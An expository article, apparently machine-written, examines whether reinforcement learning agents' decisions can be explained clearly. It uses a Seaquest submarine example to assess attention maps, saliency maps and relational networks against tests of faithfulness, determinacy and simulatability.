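# Can the decisions of reinforcement learning agents in complex environments be given one clear explanation?

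## What would it mean for an agent's decision to have one clear explanation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward in the long run. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games and to control robots. In most such systems a neural network picks the action, and a person who inspects the network finds a very large collection of numbers but no stated reason for the action. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers that try to explain such agents or to build agents that people can read directly.

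### How an agent chooses an action

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent doesn't know at the start what rules determine the new state and the reward, so it has to learn from what happens. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

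Training pushes the policy towards a high expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counted for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

Here $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 50 points 100 steps ahead counts for about 18 points now.

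Many agents rely on a Q-function, an estimate of the return that follows from one particular action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(S_t, A_t) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a\right]$$

This is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. An agent with good estimates can take the action with the highest value. In Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimate after every step, moving it towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces a table of such estimates with a neural network, or uses a network as the policy itself.

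A Q-value combines everything that might follow an action into one number. Suppose an agent estimates 31 for "up" and 24 for "down", so it goes up. In one sense the comparison explains the choice completely, but nobody can tell from the two numbers which future events account for the difference.

### A submarine goes up

The Atari game Seaquest, published in 1983, illustrates the difficulty. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, which documents the version that researchers run, the agent has 18 actions: moving in eight directions, firing, firing while moving, and doing nothing. An enemy is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if it stays under too long or hits anything other than a diver. *Graying the black box*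 (2016), which analyzes a trained Seaquest agent, adds that a submarine that surfaces with no diver aboard loses a life.

At one moment, the submarine is halfway down with one diver aboard and 12 units of oxygen left, which is low. A shark is closing in at the same depth, and a second diver is waiting a little higher up. The agent steers the submarine up.

Any onlooker can explain the submarine's move by saying that it needs air, is dodging the shark, or is fetching the diver. Each reason fits the frame, but each would lead to a different prediction of what the agent will do when the tank is full or there are no sharks. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know which prediction to believe.

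### The claim of Glanois and colleagues

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) classifies attempts to make reinforcement learning agents easier to understand. Section 6.3 covers architectural inductive bias, where the designer keeps a neural network but builds it in a form that ought to be easier to follow. Relational networks compute over objects and the links between them, logical networks imitate steps of inference from premises to conclusions, and attention-based networks read selectively from their input. The survey credits relational and logical designs with better generalisation and more efficient learning. But when the environment and its dynamics are complex, according to the survey, the representations that any of these networks learn "would not be sufficient to non-ambiguously make sense of the decision-making process".

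The paper gives no experiment or citation for this strong claim, and it defines neither "complex" nor "non-ambiguously". The nearest support comes a page earlier, where the paper remarks that one logical design, the Neural Logic Machine, is more scalable but less interpretable, and that other researchers have both defended and disputed the link between attention and explanation. These remarks give reason to doubt two of the three families, but they do not establish a general limit. The claim is an informed opinion that evidence could still support or overturn.

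Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) kept the sentence stating this opinion word for word in the journal version of *A survey on interpretable reinforcement learning*, after a revision in March 2024. They added a discussion of large language models, but no test of the opinion. In discussing open problems, they also said that full interpretability requires readable inputs, readable models of the environment and of the task, and readable decision-making, all at once. They thought that few, if any, deep methods with high-dimensional input achieved this, and that current methods could not achieve it for complex tasks like autonomous driving. They suggested solving hard problems by combining smaller methods, each of which a person can read.

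### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Glanois and colleagues distinguish two things that this field calls explanation. Interpretability is a passive quality of a model, meaning that a person can look at the policy itself and follow it. Explainability covers anything someone does from outside the model, usually after training, to give insight into a model that may be unreadable. The distinction comes from an earlier survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Glanois and colleagues also insist that both qualities depend on the audience, since an engineer, a legislator and an end user may need different things, and they mostly adopt the engineer's point of view.

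A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, can be either an interpretable policy or an explanation after the fact. The first question in a small tree might be whether oxygen is below 16. If the tree steers the submarine, it is an interpretable policy, and a person who reads it sees what produced the action. If a neural network steers and the tree only imitates it, the tree is an explanation after the fact and can misrepresent how the network chose the action.

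Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used a reinforcement learning system to illustrate how an explanation can be wrong and still persuade. One model chose the actions, and a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, generated sentences about the strategy. Lipton warned that such sentences may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they look. In Seaquest, the second model would very likely produce a remark about needing air when the submarine rises, whatever the first model had computed, because that is what a human player would say.

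Most authors still use Lipton's terms to divide interpretability into narrower concepts, the strictest of which is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noticed that this can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one decision, which may differ. A full binary tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one decision passes through only ten of them. A person can therefore check a single decision in a minute without understanding the policy as a whole.

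"Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, though Lipton argued that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He concluded that a long rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tried to measure simulatability by giving people mathematical formulas with multiple-choice questions about the output and counting the correct answers, but noted that no standard protocol exists. A decade after Lipton, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) retains his categories and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

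Under Lipton's other notion, decomposability, each input, parameter and calculation should have a meaning that a person can grasp. This rules out some very small models. A tree might test whether the pixel in row 112, column 40 is brighter than some threshold, and a patient reader could follow it to the end without learning anything about sharks. Even meaningful parts can be mistaken for reasons. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

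Lipton set reinforcement learning aside and wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model maps an input to a label. Glanois and colleagues found that his definitions are of little use for an agent as a whole, and applied the definitions to its components instead. An agent may have a readable reward function but an unreadable policy, or a readable policy that takes its input from an unreadable vision system.

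### Faithful, determinate, simulatable

The disputed sentence suggests three tests for an explanation. Because the sentence concerns the decision-making process, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it names the real cause of the action. Because the sentence also concerns ambiguity, the explanation should be determinate, meaning that it leaves only one account of why the agent chose the action. A person must also be able to understand the explanation, and the most exact standard available for this is simulatability, meaning that a person can use the explanation to work out the action by hand in reasonable time. Decomposability is a precondition, because it supplies the terms needed to state any reason. The field needs tests like these because Saulières found no unified way of comparing its methods. Of the 238 works he counted as belonging directly to the field, only 55 compared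 their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 included a user study.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the supposed cause to see whether the action changes too. Four simple policies would all send the submarine up in the example. The first sends it up when oxygen is below 16, the second when a shark is close at the same depth, and the third when a diver is waiting higher up. The fourth sends it up when oxygen is low or a shark is close.

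| Change to the scene | Air policy | Shark policy | Diver policy | Air-or-shark policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up | up | up | up |
| Tank refilled | not up | up | up | up |
| Shark removed | up | not up | up | up |
| Waiting diver removed | up | up | not up | up |
| Tank refilled and shark removed | not up | not up | up | not up |

"It went up because it was short of air" is a faithful explanation of the first policy but a false one of the second and third, although the difference can't be seen in the original frame. The fourth policy is harder to explain because no single change alters its action. Only the double change in the last row shows what the action depends on, and two explanations of it may both be correct.

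Published explanations often stop short of such a test. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) presents an agent whose attention weights, which indicate how much the network reads in from each part of the picture, can be drawn over the screen. In the Seaquest frames shown, attention stayed on the fish throughout and fell on the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out. The paper infers that the agent correctly recognises the need to refill. That may well be true, since the pattern is what one would expect of an agent that surfaces for air, but it is also compatible with a network that reads the gauge and then goes up because of the shark. Redrawing the gauge as full and leaving everything else in place would test whether the gauge reading is what makes the submarine surface.

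An explanation can pass this kind of test and still be ambiguous. Suppose experiments confirm that the gauge and the shark both influence the action, and a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that matter, highlights exactly those two. The map is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the policy goes up only when both conditions hold or needs just one of them. These two policies choose different actions once the shark leaves.

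The complete arithmetic of the network is as faithful as a description can be, but it is far too long for a person to follow. The agent in *Graying the black box* had 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, so scoring 18 actions takes 9,216 multiplications in the final step alone. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than 25 hours to work through that step for one decision, and the game requires several decisions every second.

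The opposite failure is easier to overlook because the explanation looks clear. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) gives a rule for when a submarine may surface: with a diver aboard and oxygen below 16, with oxygen below 4, or with six divers. Anyone can apply the rule in seconds, and it clearly permits surfacing in the example, where only the first condition holds. However, it was written as a safety constraint, to keep an agent from surfacing at the wrong time. As an explanation of why a trained network went up, it would be simulatable and determinate, but quite possibly unfaithful. The shark policy in the table satisfies the rule in this frame without using the oxygen gauge.

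### What makes an environment complex

Glanois and colleagues do not define "complex", so a result in one environment settles their claim only for the kinds of difficulty in that environment. Six kinds recur in the literature, and Seaquest has five of them.

One difficulty is the number of objects. JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment*, a reimplementation of the game, provides an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects in the scene and their attributes instead of a picture. The list has room for 12 sharks, 12 enemy submarines, four divers, four enemy missiles, the player's submarine and its missile, and an enemy that patrols the surface. With oxygen, lives, score and collected divers, this comes to 180 numbers. The number of possible relations grows faster than the number of objects. Among 35 objects, a single relation such as "left of" can hold or fail for 1,190 ordered pairs, so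 an explanation that mentions two of them leaves out many others that might have mattered.

The standard input to an agent is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers, rather than a list of objects. No single number represents a shark, so an explanation that refers to sharks and divers first needs some way to identify them in the image. That method may itself be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

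Some information that affects the game is not on the screen. In JAXAtari's version, the full game state includes timers that determine when the next enemies appear, and the agent's observation leaves them out. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. An agent can compensate by remembering earlier frames, but then the cause of an action may lie in one of those frames, and an explanation based only on the current frame will miss it.

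Chance can make what happens in a game differ from what the agent chose. In the current standard version of Seaquest, the Farama Foundation sets a probability of 0.25 that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the submarine may rise when the agent chose to dive. Someone who explains the submarine's movements rather than the agent's recorded choices will sometimes give a good reason for a decision the agent never made.

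In reinforcement learning, an action's reward may come long after the action. In one game studied in *Graying the black box*, shooting a shark earns points at once, but the agent had to collect six divers and bring them to the surface before it earned the reward for rescuing them. The paper attributes the agent's score of about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts, partly to this delay. The reason the agent goes up may be an event hundreds of steps away, which highlighting parts of the current frame cannot show. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists long-term consequences and the mutual dependence of actions and states among the reasons interpretability is generally harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. An agent's choices determine which situations it meets next, so an explanation that holds for the states one policy visits may fail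 in the states another policy reaches.

The Seaquest agent chooses from 18 discrete actions, so it makes sense to ask why it went up and not down under any of the policies in the table. A self-driving car or a robot arm sets a steering angle or a force on a continuous scale. There may be a clear explanation for why the car turned left, but there may be no reason a person would recognise for why it steered 4.1 degrees rather than 4.3.

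## Do attention maps show why an agent acted?

Attention-based networks are the easiest to test of the three families that Glanois and colleagues judged insufficient, because their attention weights can be drawn over the screen as an attention map, which already looks like an explanation. Whether the map shows why the agent acted depends on how the network uses the weights.

### How attention works

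Attention condenses many pieces of input into one short summary that contains more of some pieces than of others. The network turns each piece, such as a word in a sentence or a place on a screen, into two lists of numbers called a key and a value. It also produces a third list, the query, which determines what counts as a match at this step. Comparing the query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of place $i$ gives a score, and a function called the softmax turns all the scores into attention weights:

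$$s_i = \sum_{l} q_l\,k_{i,l} \qquad\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j)}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network then multiplies each place's value $v_i$ by its weight and adds the results:

$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i$$

Suppose the screen has only three places, and the query scores 3.0 against the shark, 1.3 against the oxygen gauge and 0.3 against the diver. The softmax gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so four fifths of the summary $a$ comes from the shark's value. The later layers receive only $a$, not the three separate values. The weights come from training rather than a designer's choice. Training adjusts the whole network, including the parts that produce queries, keys and values, to increase the agent's reward.

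### Two agents built to be watched

Hopes for attention in reinforcement learning rested largely on two designs. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent for Atari games that first reduces the screen to a 27 by 20 grid. Each cell has a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120, and the designers append the same 64 numbers to both to encode the cell's position. At each step, a memory network that carries information from earlier steps produces four queries, which yield four attention maps. The agent therefore decides what to look for before it processes the current frame.

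A query has one part that matches content and another that matches location. A "where" query puts its weight on content, so it can find an enemy anywhere on the screen and return the enemy's position in the summary. A "what" query puts its weight on a location and returns whatever is there. In the racing game Enduro, one map scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them by content, while another stayed on the stretch of road just ahead of the player.

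The design is a bottleneck because the part of the network that chooses the action receives visual information only through the four summaries. This did not reduce the agent's performance much. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, its median over 57 games was 407%, compared with 284% for a strong network without the bottleneck. In Seaquest, it scored 546% and the other network 8.5%.

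Mott and colleagues inferred strategies from the attention maps. In Ms. Pacman, attention ran along possible future paths, which they interpreted as planning. In Space Invaders, it stayed on one spot on each side of the ship, and the ship dodged when a bullet crossed one of these "trip wires". In the first of two tests, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. Attention moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it, fired, turned away, and came back to fire again when the fish did not disappear. This intervention shows that the fish caused the shooting, but not that the map added anything to the explanation, since an agent without attention might also shoot at a new fish.

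In the second test, which bears more directly on the maps, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play four games, including Seaquest. Its performance did not degrade. The agent therefore did not need the dark areas of the maps, at least for its score, and a viewer can rule out most of the screen as a source of the information it used. Mott and colleagues noted that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

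Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went further and made the selection all-or-nothing. Their agent cuts the image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels and compares every patch with every other. With $X$ as the table of all patches, $W_k$ and $W_q$ as two small tables of learned numbers, and $d_{in} = 147$ as the number of values in a patch, the attention weights and the importance of patch $j$ are:

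$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_{in}}}(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{importance}_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

The softmax is applied along each row, so each patch divides a total weight of one among all the patches. The agent selects the ten patches that receive the most weight and discards everything about them except their positions. A small memory network turns these 20 coordinates into an action. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work with this all-or-nothing selection, so the researchers used an evolutionary search, which tries many variants of the agent and moves towards the better ones.

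The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable numbers, and it solved two tasks. It averaged 914 points in a car race that required 900, and 1,125 in a fireball-dodging task from the game Doom that required 750. The patches it selected were mostly on road edges and fireballs. When the researchers added black bars to the sides of the racing screen, the agent still scored 900, while an earlier agent that compresses the whole image fell from 901 to 166. This supports their inference that the agent had learned to ignore irrelevant things.

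Even this agent is far from simulatable. The memory network alone needs about 2,350 multiplications per step, which would take a person more than six hours by hand at ten seconds each. The 519 patches that are not selected also have an influence, since each helps determine which ten are selected.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how badly an attention map can mislead. They replaced the grass beside the road with random noise and trained a new agent. All ten patches settled on the noise and never on the road, yet the agent averaged 577 points, enough to cover roughly two thirds of the track. The noise stops where the road begins, so the agent can presumably use the positions of the noisy patches to work out where the road is not. Someone who took the map literally would conclude that the road did not affect the steering.

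### What a weight of 0.8 leaves open

An attention weight measures how much of a place goes into the summary. What the agent does with the summary depends on later layers, which the map leaves out. Suppose the shark is to the left and its value encodes this as −1, while the values of the gauge and the diver are 0. With a weight of 0.8 on the shark, the summary is −0.8. The next layer scores "left" and "right" by multiplying the summary by a learned number for each action:

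| Agent | Number for "left" | Number for "right" | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flees sharks | +2 | −2 | −1.6 | +1.6 | right |
| Chases sharks | −2 | +2 | +1.6 | −1.6 | left |
| Disregards sharks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | depends on other inputs |

All three agents have the same attention map, with 80% of the attention on the shark. A viewer who also watches the game can tell the first two apart by how the submarine moves, but the map shows only that both attend to the shark. The third agent is harder to interpret. If it happens to move right because of something it remembers from an earlier frame, the video will look exactly as if it were fleeing the shark.

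In one language model, which uses attention between words, attention weights were nearly the same for opposite outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when such a model is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. At the moment of decision, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate how a model uses information.

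### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing had already debated this question. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on networks that classified texts, answered questions, or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

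For the first test, Jain and Wallace measured how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each word and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that agreement was lower in the more complex network because it mixes each word with its neighbours before it computes attention. A high weight on "waste" then applies to a list of numbers that may hold information from the entire review. The same worry applies to the Atari agent, whose network processes the grid positions through several layers and a memory before it applies attention to them.

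For the second test, the researchers kept the network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but very different weights, highest for "was", gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This pattern was common, but when a network recognised diabetes from a patient's record, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telling words.

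Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the alternative weights. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests.

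One test fixed all attention weights at the same value. The networks then did almost as well as before on two sets of news texts (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them), so there was nothing for attention to explain. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for one set of film-review sentences but considerably for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found for those patients are less impressive.

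The most informative test gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help that model. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
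| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than those the simpler model learned, so they contain information about which words matter. The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to other words. They succeeded, though their networks' attention differed less from the original's than in the earlier experiment. On film reviews, a network with clearly different attention scored 0.906, as good as the original.

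The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers one possible explanation, and that finding a second doesn't make the first false. They also concede that their results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Neither paper includes experiments on agents. An Atari agent chooses among up to 18 actions, so it may have fewer alternative attention weights that give the same output than a yes-or-no classifier does, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

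Their more modest defence, that attention can give people a plausible account, does not always hold either. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, compared attention with the words that human annotators had highlighted as the reason one sentence follows from another. Attention matched those words only loosely, and a simple rule that picks out words of similar meaning matched them better.

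### Saliency maps and the Atari experiments

A saliency map looks much like an attention map, but researchers produce it from outside and can do so for any network. They change a small part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Mott and colleagues used a common version that blurs the picture $X$ around one point $(i,j)$ to get $X'_{i,j}$ and compares the probabilities of the actions before and after:

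$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(X'_{i,j}) - \pi(X) \rVert^2$$

Repeating this at every point gives the map. Other versions cover a whole object with the background colour, or calculate how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In a Ms. Pacman example, the attention agent's blur map agreed well with its attention maps, which is independent evidence that the bright places affected the choice.

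A saliency map is made by changing the input, so it passes a limited version of the faithfulness test. But the formula squares the resulting change, so the map doesn't show whether blurring a point makes the agent more or less likely to go up. The method also blurs only one place at a time. No single change alters the air-or-shark policy's action, so the map would show both the gauge and the shark as unimportant.

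Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked what researchers had been concluding from such maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, some of them based on attention maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment or other direct evidence. One claim was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone might prove this wrong. Another was that attention gathers on the oxygen bar as it empties and that the submarine rises in response. *Action Q-Transformer* made the same inference four years later, again without testing it.

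One of the three claims with evidence also concerned Seaquest, but it turned out very differently. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) generated pictures that made their agent rate a given action as highly as possible. The pictures for "up" showed low oxygen, but so did those for every other action, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when short of air. When they watched it play, suffocation was indeed its main cause of death, although the explanation about air would have been easy to believe of this agent too.

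Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. They argued that blurring pixels creates images that could never occur in the game, so the network's response to them may mean little. Instead, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move objects within the game and then draws the resulting screen. They trained agents on two games and restated popular interpretations of the maps as predictions that experiments could disprove.

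The first interpretation came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so observers conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. The researchers shifted the wall sideways and mirrored the scene, and the tunnel's saliency rose or fell depending on its position. The agent had apparently not learned a general idea of a tunnel. The experiment doesn't show whether it aimed at tunnels in the usual place, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the ball went.

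The second reading was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar uses the displayed score to guide its route, because the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. To test this, the researchers froze the display, made it count down, reset it from time to time or filled it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points after every change, often because it died early, but the size of the drop varied. The saliency of the score hardly changed. The map therefore correctly indicated that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed, but it did not show how, and it looked nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly.

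The last interpretation was that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies in Amidar, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they came close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between closeness and saliency was weak or absent, depending on the enemy and the type of map. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, saliency barely changed. Observers had largely read the pattern into the maps. Again, the agent may well avoid nearby enemies, but the maps are not evidence that it does.

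Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. They tested one type of agent on two games, using three kinds of saliency map, none of which used attention weights. Their conclusion applies to attention maps only to the extent that people interpret both by the same reasoning, as they clearly do in the Seaquest cases.

### Sharper maps and maps over time

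Later work has improved the maps in two ways. Pham and Cangelosi's *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) made the locations they mark more accurate. Most networks scan the screen through overlapping windows, so one object can affect several places in the resulting grid, and a map stretched back over the screen is slightly misaligned. In Space Invaders, one map from Mott and colleagues' agent marked the enemies too far to the upper left, and another marked them too far to the lower left. Pham and Cangelosi's network scans the screen through windows that do not overlap, applies attention to the result, and only then processes it through ordinary layers with overlapping windows. Each place in its single map corresponds to one block of 6 by 6 pixels.

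Pham and Cangelosi report clear, well-placed maps in all 57 Atari games and a better average score than the older agent on the six games they compared. The maps help with decomposability because a bright spot now refers to a definite part of the screen. However, they judged interpretability by eye and did not change the highlighted objects to see whether the agent's action changed. The layers after the attention step are as hard to interpret as before, and a sharper highlight on the shark is still consistent with the agent either fleeing or chasing it.

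In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) responded to the demand for experiments. They defined "attention" as saliency summed over each whole object and averaged over 50 frames. An agent's profile might be 60% bricks and 15% ball, for example. They tracked this profile throughout training for four learning methods, two based on a Q-function and two that train the policy directly. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their results noticeably improved. The Q-function agents later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the other agents.

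If the profile reflects what the agents depend on, changing the colour of the bricks should lower the first group's scores but not the second's. When the researchers did this, the Q-function agents lost almost their entire score, while the policy-trained agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall affected neither group. One of the Q-function methods had scored about as well as the policy-trained agents before the bricks changed colour, so the profile revealed a weakness that the score did not. The researchers repeated the main comparison of profiles with three other kinds of saliency map and got the same pattern.

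A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, one of which earned no reward. Agents kept some attention on the unrewarded ball. Beylier and colleagues then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, but those with some attention left on the unrewarded ball sometimes played it. Swapping the colours did not change the results.

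These are the best results for maps of this kind, because the researchers made predictions about behaviour and tested them. However, they concern an agent's habits over many frames, not a single decision. Even if we know that an agent depends on the bricks, we don't know whether it aims at them, counts them or uses them to judge where the ball is. Beylier and colleagues say that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, so they add behavioural tests. Someone also has to define the objects before using the method, and adding up saliency for each object separately can hide relations between objects, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball.

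## Do objects and relations make an agent's reasons visible?

An attention map can put most of its weight on a shark without showing whether the agent is fleeing it or hunting it. "The shark is close and at the same depth" is closer to a reason, because it names two things and a relation between them. Relational designs, one of the three families that Glanois and colleagues judged insufficient, make an agent compute with objects and their relations. A relation explains a decision only if the agent uses it to choose the action and its name means what a reader thinks it means.

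### States made of facts

The oldest version of the idea, relational reinforcement learning, gives the agent facts instead of a picture. The usual example is the blocks world, where the agent moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. A state might contain the facts on(c, a), meaning that block c stands on block a, and clear(b), meaning that nothing stands on block b. "On" and "clear" are predicates, names for relations or properties that are true or false in each state.

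In this language, the Q-function can be a decision tree whose questions concern relations. Suppose the goal is to get block A onto block B, success earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two questions are then enough to separate good moves from bad ones:

| Question about the move | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it put A on B? | value 1 | ask the next question |
| Will A and B both be clear afterwards? | value 0.9 | value 0.81 or less |

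A and B are variables that stand for any two blocks, so the tree works however many other blocks there are. If the agent lifts c off a, the reason is that this leaves a and b clear. This explanation is clear by all three tests because the tree produced the value, a person can follow the tree in seconds, and each move leads down only one path.

Much of this clarity came from people, who had to define the predicates for *Q*-learning agents of this kind. *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013) points this out and notes that experiments with these agents covered simple problems, such as putting every block on the table. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Džeroski and colleagues tested the approach in 2001 on three goals: building one tower, unstacking everything, and putting one particular block on another. Each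 goal had its own policy, though the policies worked to some degree with anywhere from three to ten blocks.

In Seaquest, someone would have to write a program that finds the shark in the picture, then decide at what distance a shark counts as close. The agent's reasons would be readable because a person had chosen all the words beforehand, but they would leave out anything important that those words didn't cover.

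### Relations learned from pixels

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the relations without the handmade symbols. Their network condenses the picture into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers that includes the cell's coordinates. Every cell counts as an entity, whether it holds an object, part of one, or nothing. The network then applies the attention formula once for each entity, giving it a weighted mixture of all the entities. Their agent for the video game StarCraft II has 64 entities, so this takes 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair.

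A small network processes each mixture and adds the result to the entity's old numbers. The agent can repeat this round several times, so later rounds can build on relations found in earlier ones. Finally, it keeps the highest value of each feature across the grid and computes the action from those values.

The researchers designed a puzzle game, Box-World, that requires reasoning about relations between objects. Coloured keys and locked boxes are scattered around a room of 12 by 12 pixels. Each key can be used once, on a lock of its own colour, and most boxes contain another key. One box holds a gem worth 10 points. Only one sequence of boxes leads to it, and opening a box on a wrong branch ends the level. An agent with a blue key may face two blue locks and have to work out which one leads to the gem.

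Zambaldi and colleagues compared their agent with one that used ordinary image-processing layers instead of the relational rounds. Both agents trained on levels that required opening one to four boxes.

| Levels | Solved with relational rounds | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | more than 98% | less than 75% |
| Six boxes to open | more than 88% | 5% |
| Eight or ten boxes to open | more than 88% | 0% |
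| Key and lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

During training, the pairs in the last row appeared only on wrong branches. The relational agent still used them correctly, so it had evidently learned something general about keys and locks rather than a list of useful combinations.

Zambaldi and colleagues then examined the weights. In one set, the weight from each key went mostly to the locks it could open, and in another it went mostly to the agent's own position. Since a key and its lock have the same colour, the first pattern might have reflected only the matching colours. The researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours, so that a key no longer resembled its lock. The weights still linked keys with the right locks, in both directions. The researchers suggested that the network might have learned a general notion like the predicate unlocks(key,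 lock).

This is stronger evidence than most attention maps have, because the interpretation led to a correct prediction about new levels. But the researchers did not alter the weights to see whether the agent's choice changed. The weights also don't explain the hardest part of the decision, which is why the agent prefers one lock when a blue key fits two blue locks. The key has weight on both, and Zambaldi and colleagues describe the weights as reflecting the agent's options. The preference depends on later calculations that nobody has interpreted.

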